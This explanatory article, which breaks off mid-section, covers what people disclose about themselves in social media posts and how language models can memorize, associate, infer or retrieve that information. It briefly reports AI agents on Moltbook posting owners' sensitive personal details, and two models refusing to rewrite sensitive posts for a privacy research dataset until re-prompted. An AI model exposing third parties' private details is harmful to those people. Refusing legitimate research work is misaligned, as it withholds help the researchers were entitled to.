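# Self-disclosure on social media and what AI models learn from it

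## What do self-disclosure and "absorbing" a post mean?

Self-disclosure is telling others personal information about oneself. People did this in letters, confessionals and consulting rooms long before social media, but a social media post may stay readable for years, by people and software its author never had in mind. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect public posts along with much of the rest of the web and use them as training data, the text from which a model learns. Commentators describe this as a model "absorbing" a post, but the word covers several different events, and what a stranger could later find out about the author depends on which one happened.

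The psychologist Sidney Jourard made self-disclosure a field of research. Jourard (1958), in *A Study of Self-Disclosure*, asked how much of what we know about ourselves we tell others. The same year, he and a colleague, Lasakow, published a questionnaire that was the field's most widely used instrument for several decades, according to Farber (2006), in *Self-Disclosure in Psychotherapy*. Jourard defined self-disclosure as permitting one's true self to be known to others, but Farber points out that this leaves open what a "true self" is. In 1973 the psychologist Cozby defined it more broadly, as any information about oneself that person A verbally communicates to person B, a definition quoted by Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*. This covers a shoe size as well as a bereavement, and the information doesn't have to be intimate or even true. Other researchers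 limit the term to truthful and intentional statements that leave someone more vulnerable.

For social media the broad definition works better, because a detail that seems harmless, such as a pet's name or a shift pattern, can help a stranger identify someone. *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (Dou, Krsek and colleagues, 2023) uses a similarly broad definition in studying Reddit posts.

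Cozby's definition also includes a recipient, person B, who on a public forum is anyone who comes across the post. The benefits Farber lists, including closeness, validation and relief from a painful secret, mostly depend on who B is and how B responds. So does the danger Jourard saw, that people who know us well may use what they know for their own gain.

### One post, marked up

Take an invented post, of a kind common on advice forums:

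> 27F, night-shift nurse in Leeds, back living with my mum, can't stop crying since the diagnosis.

It has sixteen words and touches on seven personal attributes, that is, facts about a person.

| Wording | Attribute | What the words state | What they only suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27F | Age and gender | 27, female | |
| night-shift nurse | Career | She is a nurse and works nights | A hospital or care home employs her |
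| in Leeds | Location | She works in Leeds, in northern England | She lives in or near the city |
| back living with my mum | Family | She lives with her mother | She had moved out, and something went wrong |
| can't stop crying | Feelings | She cries a great deal | Grief, fear, perhaps depression |
| since the diagnosis | Health | Someone has had a diagnosis | It is hers, it is recent and it is serious |

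The third column lists explicit disclosures, statements that name the attribute. The fourth lists what a reader can infer from implicit clues, wording that points to an attribute without stating it. The health row shows how easily the two can be confused. The diagnosis could be the nurse's own, as most readers will assume, but it could equally be her mother's, and the nurse may have moved home to look after her. Either way, strangers also learn something from the post about the mother, who disclosed nothing herself.

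Researchers who label such text now treat the clues separately. *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026), a study of what people told a planning assistant about themselves, lists "inference" separately from the topic of the disclosure in its labelling scheme. This separation is useful in practice because removing a private attribute from a text does not always stop a reader from inferring it from the surrounding words, as Sousa and Kern (2022) note in *How to Keep Text Private?*, a review of privacy methods for language software. For example, if someone deletes "Leeds" from a post, the word "mum" still makes it unlikely that the author is American.

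The post contains no personally identifiable information (PII) in the narrow sense of details that single out a person, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. A filter that deletes only those details would not change it. Dou and colleagues black out a name and an Instagram handle as PII in the examples they print from their Reddit collection, but leave ages, debts and illnesses visible.

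Personal data, the legal term, is much wider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, through location data, an online identifier or factors specific to her health or her economic or social identity. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which would apply to a nurse in Leeds, has the same definition. Her post very probably falls under it. Her username is an online identifier, and even without one a colleague on the same ward might recognise a 27-year-old who works nights and has just moved back in with her mother. Ireland's Data Protection Commission acknowledges in *What is personal data?* that it is sometimes unclear whether data is personal. The European Commission has proposed making the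 test depend on who holds the data, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the compromise text the Council presidency circulated on 21 May 2026 deleted that change.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Training software then works through the corpus, the whole collection of training text. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable.

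Suppose the corpus contains the nurse's post and the software has reached "27F, night-shift nurse in". The model might give "London" a probability of 2% and "Leeds" 0.1% (the figures are made up). The next word is "Leeds". The usual measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, which is 6.9 for 0.1%, 0.7 for 50%, and zero for 100%. The adjustment makes "Leeds" slightly more probable after the same words, which lowers the error. The software then moves on to the comma, then to "back", and so on through billions or trillions of words.

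Training on a post makes tiny changes to a great many of the model's parameters, on top of the changes from every other text, rather than saving a copy of the post as a file. From any one sentence, the model mostly learns general patterns, such as that people open posts with tags like "27F", that nurses work nights, and that "crying" often follows "can't stop". But training treats a diagnosis the same way as a recipe, and nothing in the procedure limits learning to general patterns. If the same sentence recurs in the corpus, or appears again during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of text), the small changes can add up until the model can produce that particular sentence. Researchers call this memorization, meaning that the model stores specific training content that someone can recover from its outputs or its probabilities.

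"The model absorbed my post" can therefore mean that the post changed the model's parameters, as every training text does, or that the model memorized the post, which happens with only some texts.

### Four routes from a post to an answer

A chatbot's answer could reveal something about the nurse in four ways, two of which can happen even if the training data contained nothing by or about her.

A model absorbs a post most plainly when it can reproduce the text verbatim. For example, someone types "27F, night-shift nurse in" and the model continues with "Leeds, back living with my mum" and the rest of the post. A long, unusual match is hard to explain unless the post, or a copy or quotation of it, was in the training data. A short match is weak evidence, since any competent model may finish "can't stop" with "crying".

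Association is a learned link between a name or username and an attribute, whatever the wording. For example, a model asked what a certain Reddit user does for a living might answer that she is a nurse in Yorkshire, a phrase she never wrote. This too depends on training data, though not necessarily on this post, since a friend's reply that mentions her job would be enough. The post itself contains no name, so if the developer removed usernames when turning web pages into training text, a model could not learn from the post whose job or diagnosis it describes.

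Attribute inference means working out an unstated attribute from clues in a text. Here someone pastes the post into a chatbot and asks about its author. Even if the model was never trained on the post, it was trained on a great deal of other text about nurses, Leeds and people who move back in with their parents. From this it can infer that she is British, probably works in a hospital and has recently had a serious setback. Keeping her post out of the training data would therefore not prevent the inference. The output may also be wrong, for instance about whose diagnosis it was.

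In retrieval, the system fetches a live page or a stored document when it answers. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a case from Weibo, a Chinese social network whose AI search feature looks up users' posts and summarises them with the model DeepSeek-R1. In April 2025, users found that searching for someone's user ID could bring up personal details. Some suspected that the feature was also drawing on private posts, but this was not confirmed. Retrieval can use a post only if the search can reach it that day, whether or not any model ever trained on it.

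The routes can combine, as when a system fetches three of the nurse's posts and infers something that none of them states. A correct answer alone does not show which route produced it, because "she is a nurse in Leeds" could come from memory, from a search or from a clue in the question. To tell the routes apart, a tester has to switch off web access, keep hints out of the question, and check how often the model gives the same answer about people for whom it is false.

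Mireshghallah and Li make similar distinctions. They separate a model's roles as a data store, an inference engine and a search engine, and they treat leaks of meaning without the original wording, which include association, as a neglected extension of the first role. Two further categories cover what users type into chatbots or hand over to AI agents. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 5.8% with inferring attributes from available text or images, and 0.2%, about three papers, with gathering details that are already online. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and its labels matched a human check on 96% of a sample of 50. The count measures research attention, not harm, but it helps explain why "memorization" so often stands in for the whole problem. The term "attribute inference attack"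 adds to the confusion. Their scheme places it under training data leakage because in that literature it usually means recovering a missing field of a training record, not reading clues in a post.

### Why a public post can still be private

Privacy norms may still apply to the nurse's post, even though it was on a public site. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it while writing about surveillance in public places. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that the way information is gathered and spread must suit the context it comes from and follow that context's norms of distribution. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) adds that being in public does not mean that "anything goes". For example, it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition, but this doesn't entitle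 the doctor to tell their employer.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) restates the theory in a form that can be applied step by step. Privacy is appropriate information flow, and a flow is described by five things: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. On the forum, the nurse is both subject and sender, the recipients are other members, the data is a diagnosis and a state of mind, and the terms are roughly those of any support group, where people share their troubles with each other. When a company collects the post for training, the subject and the words stay the same, but the sender is now a platform or a web crawler, the recipient is an AI developer and possibly, later, anyone with a chatbot account, and the terms are whatever the site's conditions of use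 allow. Mireshghallah and Li observe that nobody consented to the use of such "public" text for AI training. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which deals with the memory features of chatbots, calls this kind of transfer "contextual migration", meaning that information moves from a context that properly held it to one with different norms.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that the theory relies on existing norms and so cannot condemn a practice once it is established, which would make training on posts acceptable if it went on long enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum have at least a partial reply, which is that a norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes of its context. A support forum exists so that people can speak frankly and get help. If members write less because they learn that their posts about hard times may resurface elsewhere, the new norm damages the forum, however common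 it has become. Whether they do write less is an empirical question.

Inference is harder for the theory to handle, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge, because a series of appropriate disclosures can let someone derive an inappropriate one. But they resist the conclusion that AI can infer "everything from everything", and they criticise systems that claim to detect depression from the colours in a person's photographs. The words "can't stop crying" are better evidence of depression than colours are, but they are not a diagnosis.

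Under contextual integrity, not every use of the nurse's post is a violation. If a model retains from it only that nurses work nights, almost nothing about her has reached anyone. But if a model gives her diagnosis to a stranger who typed in her username, information she shared with a support group has reached someone she never chose to tell. That may be unacceptable even though anyone could read the original page.

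## What do people reveal about themselves in posts?

The nurse's post is invented, but researchers have collected real posts like it and counted what people say in them. Most of this work uses Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums called subreddits, where people usually write under pseudonyms. Reddit suits researchers because its posts are public, often run to several sentences, and stay attached to an account, which lets them follow one person's writing over years.

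### Nineteen kinds of disclosure

The most detailed count comes from Dou and colleagues. Two people read 10,000 Reddit posts and found self-disclosure in 2,415, just under a quarter. The team sampled these posts from a public copy of Reddit's 35.86 million posts from December 2022. They first excluded posts marked as adult and posts that moderators had removed, together more than two-fifths of the total, and kept only those that language-identification software recognised as English. They then drew the 10,000 at random from the remaining 4.01 million and restored the comment threads beneath them.

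Seven students then highlighted every passage in which someone revealed something personal and put each passage in one of 19 categories. Their instructions were to highlight only explicit disclosures, and to include enough of the sentence to show that the writer was talking about themselves, so "I live in the US" rather than "US". They highlighted 4,748 passages (rounded to 4,800 in the paper), or about two per post. The last column of the table shows how well the students agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

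| Category | Passages | Share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 783 | 16.5% | 0.53 |
| Family | 543 | 11.4% | 0.70 |
| Location | 525 | 11.1% | 0.71 |
| Occupation | 428 | 9.0% | 0.66 |
| Age | 308 | 6.5% | 0.80 |
| Relationship status | 287 | 6.0% | 0.48 |
| Mental health | 285 | 6.0% | 0.45 |
| Age and gender in one tag ("20F") | 248 | 5.2% | 0.88 |
| Education | 229 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| Pet | 192 | 4.0% | 0.48 |
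| Appearance | 173 | 3.6% | 0.68 |
| Finance | 153 | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| Husband or boyfriend | 148 | 3.1% | 0.78 |
| Wife or girlfriend | 144 | 3.0% | 0.70 |
| Gender | 110 | 2.3% | 0.79 |
| Race or nationality | 99 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| Sexual orientation | 58 | 1.2% | 0.58 |
| Name | 21 | 0.4% | not given |
| Contact details | 14 | 0.3% | not given |

Health, family, location and occupation make up nearly half of the passages. The row for age leaves out tags like "20F", which state both age and gender. Including these tags brings age to 556 passages, second only to health, and gender to 358.

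Thirty-five passages, fewer than one in a hundred, give names or contact details. Almost all the rest are ordinary sentences about someone's life. The paper's examples are made up but modelled on the real posts. One person keeps two musk turtles, and another is so tall that nobody can sit behind them.

The nurse's post would probably get five labels: age and gender, occupation, location, family, and mental health. "Can't stop crying" counts as mental health because the guidelines define that category as feelings, state of mind or suicidal thoughts, with or without a diagnosis. "Since the diagnosis" might get no label, because the health category requires a specific illness, medicine or test.

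The corpus covers one language, one platform and one month, and it leaves out adult posts, so it shows little about what people reveal about sex. Overall agreement between annotators was a modest 0.54. Some of the disagreement is about where a passage starts and stops. Mental health passages average 17 words, compared with 1.4 for combined age and gender tags, so they leave much more room to differ. When two students marked the same mental health disclosures, they agreed on only 37% of the words that either had highlighted. Most of the corpus had no second annotator, since only the last two of ten batches went to two. Health leads location by enough that these problems don't change their order, but relationship status (287) and mental health (285) are too close to rank.

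A label records what someone wrote, which may not be true. In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 Reddit users. Some said they changed their age or gender in posts to protect themselves.

### Counting people instead of posts

Most people who post disclose something about themselves at some point, even if only a quarter of posts contain a disclosure. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3.6 million comments by about 13,000 members of r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Only 16% of the comments contained a phrase typical of self-disclosure, but all except about 400 members had used one at least once. About 11,200 members,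 or 86%, had at some point stated a demographic fact such as age or gender.

These figures are rough because the software matched fixed phrases. When the researchers read 100 comments from each group, 9 to 25 were not clean disclosures. Everyone in the sample had also written at least 20 comments on the subreddit, and an occasional visitor would reveal less. Still, the figure per person matters more than the figure per post to anyone worried about being recognised, because a reader can combine details from many posts.

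The largest group in that study, with 254,755 comments, was attitudes, such as a view on policing or on computers in exams. None of Dou and colleagues' 19 categories covers opinions, religion or politics.

In *RedDust*, Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2020) used a cruder method on a much larger scale. They searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 for stock wording, such as "I am a" followed by one of about a thousand job titles, or a tag like "I [35m]". This gave them the ages of 122,200 users, the hobbies of 89,070, the professions of 74,860, the gender of 54,880 and the family status of 11,770. The paper's total of over 300,000 users is the sum of these five numbers, so someone who gave both an age and a job may be counted twice. Three people checked 250 of the labels and judged 94% correct. Half of the errors were in family status, where the search also matched phrases like "partner in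 crime".

RedDust shows how many people describe themselves in wording predictable enough for a simple text search to find, so it can't show how common each kind of disclosure is. The figure for family status is probably low because the researchers excluded anyone who had stated two different values. A man who mentioned a girlfriend one year and wrote that he was single the next would be left out. In Dou and colleagues' corpus, partners and relationship status together account for 579 passages, more than age.

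### The community changes the mix

People reveal different things in different places. In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues (2025) studied people who face a higher risk of harm if someone exposes them. They started with the 500 most active members of r/lgbt, 100 of whom had since deactivated their accounts, and gathered what the other 400 had written across Reddit between 2016 and 2020. They kept posts and comments containing words like "I" or "our". Two annotators labelled a random sample of 3,264 and found that 1,183 revealed something personal.

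Gender was the most common disclosure, with 610 passages, followed by sexuality with 462, employment with 288, family with 269 and mental health with 200. Sexuality made up about 16% of the passages, compared with 1% in Dou and colleagues' general sample. Names were also more common, with 118 passages, or 4%. The method explains part of the difference, since these annotators also marked implicit clues, such as a mention of uterine cancer that indirectly reveals the writer's sex at birth. But the subject of the forum must explain much of it, and the people with the most to lose from exposure were writing about the attribute that puts them at risk.

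That risk is also why the team did not publish the posts. They had three language models rewrite each revealing post in the same style but with different personal details, removed the rewrites that were too easy to link to an original, and released the rest. The synthetic dataset has about 2,900 posts. Two of the models at first refused to rewrite some posts on sensitive subjects, and the researchers had to prompt them again.

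People typing to a chatbot have no human audience in mind, so their messages are a useful comparison with social media posts. In the most recent large measurement, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model classified 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages as containing personal information. Work or schooling was the most common subject, at 25.1% of those messages, ahead of everyday habits and lifestyle at 18.7% and the user's state of mind at 11.6%. Personal identifiers made up 2%. Dou and colleagues found a similar emphasis on work in a small sample of shared ChatGPT conversations, where 105 messages containing personal information had 75 mentions of an occupation and 31 of a location. Health, the largest category on Reddit, hardly appeared. This may be because people take their troubles to forums but use chatbots for tasks such as writing CVs.

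*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial PII detector flagged something in more than 70% of queries in a sample of chatbot conversations. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that identifiers are rare, because the figure measures how often strings that look like identifiers occur in what people paste and type, not how often they identify themselves. The detector counted any name of a person or organisation, including characters in stories that users had asked for, and it sometimes mistook computer code for a web address.

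### Feelings bring facts with them

People reveal feelings and facts about themselves in posts, and a single sentence can reveal both. *A Semantics-based Approach to Disclosure Classification in User-Generated Online Content* (Akiti, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2020) defines emotional disclosure as revealing feelings towards something or someone, and informational disclosure as revealing objective personal information such as age, career or address.

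One study used 12,860 labelled sentences from comments on two subreddits: r/OffMyChest, where people say things they can't tell anyone they know, and r/CasualConversation, which is for friendly talk about anything. It reports emotional disclosure in 31% of the sentences and informational disclosure in 38%, although its separate counts for the two forums imply 35% for informational disclosure. Despite the forums' different purposes, emotional disclosure was only slightly more common on r/OffMyChest (32%) than on r/CasualConversation (29%). However, all the threads were about husbands, wives, boyfriends or girlfriends, and people may be less emotional when discussing other subjects.

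Chen, Wu and Yang (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Models via Data Augmentation for Classifying Interactive Affective Responses*, give examples of emotional and informational disclosure from the same dataset. The emotional example, "Im crying a lot of tears of joy right now", tells a stranger almost nothing about the writer's life. In the informational example, someone writes that their stepfather will walk them down the aisle. This expresses no feeling, but it reveals a wedding and a parent's remarriage, and may lead readers to guess about the father.

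Purely emotional sentences like the first are safe to publish but rarely bring much help. People who want comfort or advice have to explain what caused the feeling, which usually means disclosing a fact. The nurse, for example, can't stop crying "since the diagnosis". Someone who is angry has to say who they are angry with, often a relative. Akiti and colleagues found that words for family relationships were much more closely tied to informational disclosure than to emotional disclosure, so someone who complains about a cousin reveals part of their family tree as well as their anger.

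The mental health passages in Dou and colleagues' corpus average 17 words, the longest of any category, and can reveal more than a mood. In one example sentence, the writer mentions both a suicidal thought and having taken antidepressants for six months. Someone reading the post to offer sympathy would also learn about the prescription and roughly when it began.

People also express their distress in more than one post. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, searched Reddit for posts from 2024 that contained both a mental health term and a phrase such as "was diagnosed with", and found 83,140 users. Many of them were probably not disclosing a condition of their own, and the team applied strict rules about wording and activity that cut the group to 739 people across eight conditions, from depression to autism. The team set aside one post per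 person that named the diagnosis, then searched the group's other 89,605 posts for words describing difficulties typical of each person's condition.

Such words appeared both before and after the diagnosis post. For six of the eight conditions, they were more frequent in the month before the post than at any other time in the preceding year. But no condition showed a statistically significant rise when the researchers compared each author's posts from that month with the same author's posts from at least six months before the disclosure, so the results don't establish that distress builds up to a disclosure. The word lists also caught only 37% of the difficulties that two human coders agreed on in the posts the team checked by hand. The safer conclusion is that someone who deleted the one post naming a diagnosis would leave plenty of related writing behind.

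Readers' votes do little to explain why people write this way. Ma and colleagues tested 360 correlations between what people wrote and the votes and comments they received, and only 9 held up after correction for the number of tests. In *BERT-based Ensembles for Modeling Disclosure and Support in Conversational Social Media Text*, Dadu, Pant and Mamidi (2020) found a correlation of just 0.046 between emotional disclosure and a comment's score in the OffMyChest data.

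### People who had no say

People who write about their own lives often write about other people too. In Dou and colleagues' corpus, 543 passages concern family members and another 292 mention a husband, wife, boyfriend or girlfriend, together more than one in six of all passages. Some reveal very little, such as that the writer and their girlfriend applied for something. Others reveal more about the relative than about the writer. Krsek and colleagues' example for the family category gives the ages of a brother and a husband and reports that the two fought at a family dinner.

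The guidelines put everything people reveal about their relatives under "family", whether it is a brother's age or a father's cancer, so the corpus can't show what kinds of things they reveal. If the diagnosis in the nurse's post is her mother's, it would also count as "family" and not as one of the 783 health passages. The posts therefore disclose the health of more people than the health row suggests.

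Posts can reveal information about people other than the poster, a problem researchers call interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems protect bystanders, defines it as occurring when a task done for one user may reveal information about others who have not consented. In one of its invented scenarios, a woman wants to post about an evening with two friends, which would reveal to her colleagues where the friends were and how close the three of them are. People who post are often aware of this problem. Participants in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of how people manage their privacy, worried about what they shared about friends and children, and one said that "they didn't consent to it."

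Since early 2026, the third party whose details are posted can also be the owner of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its owner. On the social network Moltbook, these agents write the posts. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected posts from the site's first week and matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts. They found that 34.6% of the agents had posted sensitive personal information about their owners that was not in the agent's public profile, ranging from details of their jobs to their health and finances. In these cases, neither the owner nor anyone they knew had decided to write the information down. A language model judged whether posts contained such information, and the owners were not typical of the public, since they were early adopters who had given an agent access to their files or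 conversations.

### What the categories leave out

Researchers devised the 19 categories and refined them over three rounds of trial labelling. When Krsek and colleagues showed Reddit users software that highlights these categories in their posts, the users named several kinds of disclosure that it missed.

Participants had posted about illegal or abusive behaviour, including harassment, and about addiction. One who had written about an estranged relative was afraid that he would find the post and start sending messages. People who had asked for advice about a spouse's drinking or drug use worried that the spouse would recognise the description, while those who had written about their own habits worried about friends who knew their username. Another participant had asked about the small town where a parent was born, and realised that someone from there might identify the family.

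Users also wanted the software to flag dates and times, events such as a graduation or a birthday party, arguments, and word-for-word quotations from messages. These mean little to a stranger, but anyone who was at the party or sent the message can recognise them. The 19 categories mostly describe what a person is like, but these users were often more worried about revealing what had happened and who else was there.

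Drug use and sexual preferences can also be missed. Mireshghallah and colleagues found both in chatbot conversations where the PII detector had flagged nothing, and Dou's and Jangra's teams both excluded adult posts from their Reddit data before counting. If the nurse had written "since last Tuesday's diagnosis" in her short post, the day would have had no label under any category, though it could have been enough for a colleague who covered her shift to identify her.

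## Why do people misjudge how sensitive their posts are?

The nurse may have thought her post was safe because she left out her name, but a colleague could still recognise her. Mistakes like this have several causes, which often act together. Some researchers doubt that they are mistakes, and argue that people knowingly accept the risk because they need the help.

### Help comes now, harm comes later

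A post asking for support can bring sympathy within minutes, while any harm is hard to picture and may come years later or not at all. Krsek and colleagues contrast the obvious benefit of complaining about one's in-laws to sympathetic strangers with the vaguer worry that a partner might recognise who wrote the post. Vitak and Kim (2014) describe a similar trade-off among Facebook users, who hoped for closeness or relief from distress but risked hurt feelings.

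One part of the problem is what economists call hyperbolic discounting. The weight people give to a future event falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly, so the same person can sincerely hold a cautious rule and break it on a bad night. A common formula divides the event's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that sympathy is worth 20 points to the nurse, that a colleague recognising her a year later would do her 100 points of harm, and that k is 1 per month (all three figures are made up). On the night she posts, the sympathy counts in full and the harm counts as 100/13, or about 8, so she posts. If she had decided a year in advance, the sympathy would have counted as 20/13, or about 1.5, and the harm as 100/25, or 4, so she would have decided against posting.

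The 2010 slide deck *Privacy Behavioral Economics and the Illusion of Control* lists research findings that include hyperbolic discounting in how people value privacy, and overconfidence and optimism in what they disclose. These findings are about privacy choices in general, so they suggest why people might overshare on a forum but don't measure how much they do.

### A larger audience than people imagine

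People also underestimate how many people see their posts. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013) compared Facebook users' guesses with the site's logs. In one survey, 589 people guessed how many friends had seen one of their recent posts. The median guess was 20, but the median actual audience was 78. Another 542 people guessed how many usually saw what they shared. Their median guess was 50, but a median of 180 friends had seen at least one of their posts in the previous month.

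Respondents had little information for estimating how many people saw their posts. When asked about their method, 23% said they had guessed, 21% had worked from likes and comments, and 15% had assumed that some fraction of their friends saw each post. None of the methods was more accurate than guessing. The logs, which covered about 220,000 US users in June 2012, help explain this. Posts with no likes or comments still reached a median of 29% of the author's friends, and the figure for a single post could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 55%. Even a statistical model that combined likes, comments and number of friends explained only 27% of the variation in reach. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that when a post gets no response, it may be more comfortable to believe that nobody saw it than that many people saw it and nobody liked it.

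In the logs, a post counted as viewed once it had stayed on screen for 0.9 seconds, so some of these viewers may not have read it, but inattention is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The gap may not do any harm, since only 3% of respondents wanted a smaller audience than they thought they had, and nearly half wanted a larger one. But everyone in the sample shared only with friends, and someone who wants more friends to see a holiday photo may not want strangers to read about a diagnosis.

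Who sees a post often matters more than how many people do. Krsek and colleagues, citing a 2011 study of Facebook regrets by Yang Wang and others, write that people do not always foresee who might see what they share. One participant in their own study had repeatedly seen posters on r/AmItheAsshole add a note saying that "so and so found it".

### Pseudonyms and privacy settings can encourage disclosure

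Reddit users often rely on a pseudonym for protection, but it hides only their name and leaves the facts in their posts visible. Krsek and colleagues cite research on "benign disinhibition", people's tendency to disclose more when they feel secure and hard to identify.

Privacy settings can create a similar sense of safety. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012) distinguish between control over releasing information, over who can access it, and over how others use it. Harm depends mostly on how others use the information, but people have the most control over releasing it. The researchers predicted that feeling in control of the release would distract people from what could happen afterwards.

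To test this, they asked 132 students to fill in a survey of 40 optional questions for a planned campus networking site. One group read that the site would publish a profile based on their answers, and the other that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. The random draw reduced the students' control, but it halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Even so, this group answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the group whose profiles were certain to appear.

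Students who carefully weighed benefits against harms would not produce this result. Suppose that publishing an answer brings a student a benefit B and a harm H, so that answering is worthwhile under certain publication when B is greater than H. If the site publishes with probability p, the expected gain is p(B − H), which is smaller but still positive for the same questions, so the student should still answer them. The effort of answering could outweigh this smaller gain, since a student makes it whether or not the site publishes. But the two groups wrote about the same amount in reply to open questions, and the drop was largest for the intrusive questions, which suggests that the students were worried and not just unmotivated.

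In a second experiment, with 200 students, some read that faculty members would also have access to the site. This made them clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but the effect was much smaller, and just short of statistical significance, when publication was certain. Carnegie Mellon University (2012) reports in its summary of the research that people with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences. These findings come from questionnaires, which students had little to gain by answering. Someone who badly wants advice may pay less attention to privacy settings.

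The look of a site can mislead people too. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) found in four experiments that people's willingness to reveal sensitive information depends on context. Brandimarte and colleagues summarise this research as showing that a promise of privacy can make people reveal less, while a survey that feels informal can make them reveal more just when they should be careful. A forum where strangers share confessions feels similarly informal.

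### Clues are harder to notice than statements

Someone who writes "I'm a nurse" knows that she has revealed her job, but she may not notice when she reveals it indirectly. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice such clues. In June and July 2025, they showed each of 240 US adults four short texts from SynthPAI, a collection of invented online comments. Each text contained clues to one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight. They then learned which attribute the clues pointed to and tried to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it.

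A participant's score was the share of the four target attributes that they had rated likely or very likely. Because two of the five ratings counted as correct, someone answering at random would average 0.40. The participants averaged 0.48. Eight per cent of them spotted all four attributes and 14% spotted none. They recognised location most often, 67% of the time, followed by relationship status, at more than 60%. They recognised occupation only 21% of the time, well below chance, and the other attributes at close to the chance rate.

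This score ignores false alarms, so someone who rated everything as likely would get a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the seven others. Participants averaged 0.58, which the researchers again compare with 0.40 for random answers. But that baseline assumes people choose the neutral middle rating a fifth of the time, and a neutral rating always counts as wrong. Someone who guessed but avoided the middle rating would average 0.50, so on this measure too, participants were only a little better than chance.

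Some of the participants' errors were reasonable. One text, supposedly by a taxi driver, says that turning 30 was "chill" and that people respected the writer "driving them around more". Participants most often chose age for texts with clues to occupation, and this text does mention the writer's age. In another text, the writer is proud of finally learning to sort laundry, which is meant to show that the writer is single. A participant could reasonably see no sign of that, since the inference relies on a stereotype.

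The texts were also about invented strangers, and a real nurse knows more about what her shift pattern reveals than a survey participant reading about it. But a practice question had already alerted participants that the texts contained clues, and few people look for clues in their own posts before publishing them, so everyday awareness may well be lower than these scores suggest.

Participants struggled to remove the clues even when they knew what the text revealed. Only 28% of their rewrites stopped a model from making the inference, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which received the same information. The successful rewrites usually changed the words that gave the clue. For example, one text said that an "MBA felt right" and had opened doors. A participant who replaced "MBA" with "getting my degree" hid the type of degree, while another who deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA" did not. In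 the taxi driver's text, one participant changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides", but the model could still infer the job.

Wang and colleagues classified the methods used in 124 of the rewrites. Some rewrites combined several methods.

| Method | Rewrites | Blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 74 | 37% |
| Deleting words | 41 | 63% |
| Abstraction (using less specific words) | 24 | 67% |
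| Making the text ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites in this sample, so the percentages are much higher than they would be across all rewrites. The last two rows also have too few examples to rank. The clearest result is that people most often paraphrased, which usually changed the wording but left the clue in place.

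### Some uses did not exist yet

Nobody who posted on Reddit in 2012 could have weighed the chance that a chatbot would learn from the post, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. It would be unfair to call this a misjudgement. People who post now can know that developers train models on public text, especially if the platform tells them. But they still can't know which developers will use a given post, what later models will be able to infer from it, or who will ask those models to do so.

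Many people also misunderstand what a model does. Wang and colleagues cite research in which users mistook language models for search engines or databases. Deleting a post does not change a model that has already trained on it, but someone who makes this mistake might expect the post to disappear from a chatbot's answers as soon as it is deleted. That could happen if the chatbot was retrieving the post from the site.

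### What people keep after a warning

If people simply fail to notice what they disclose, pointing it out should change what they write. Krsek and colleagues' interviews in the summer of 2023 come close to testing this. Each of the 21 participants, all US residents, brought a Reddit post they had privacy concerns about. They then shared a second post from a throwaway account, or drafted one they had hesitated to publish. Software trained on Dou and colleagues' Reddit corpus highlighted possible disclosures, and participants discussed the highlights one by one.

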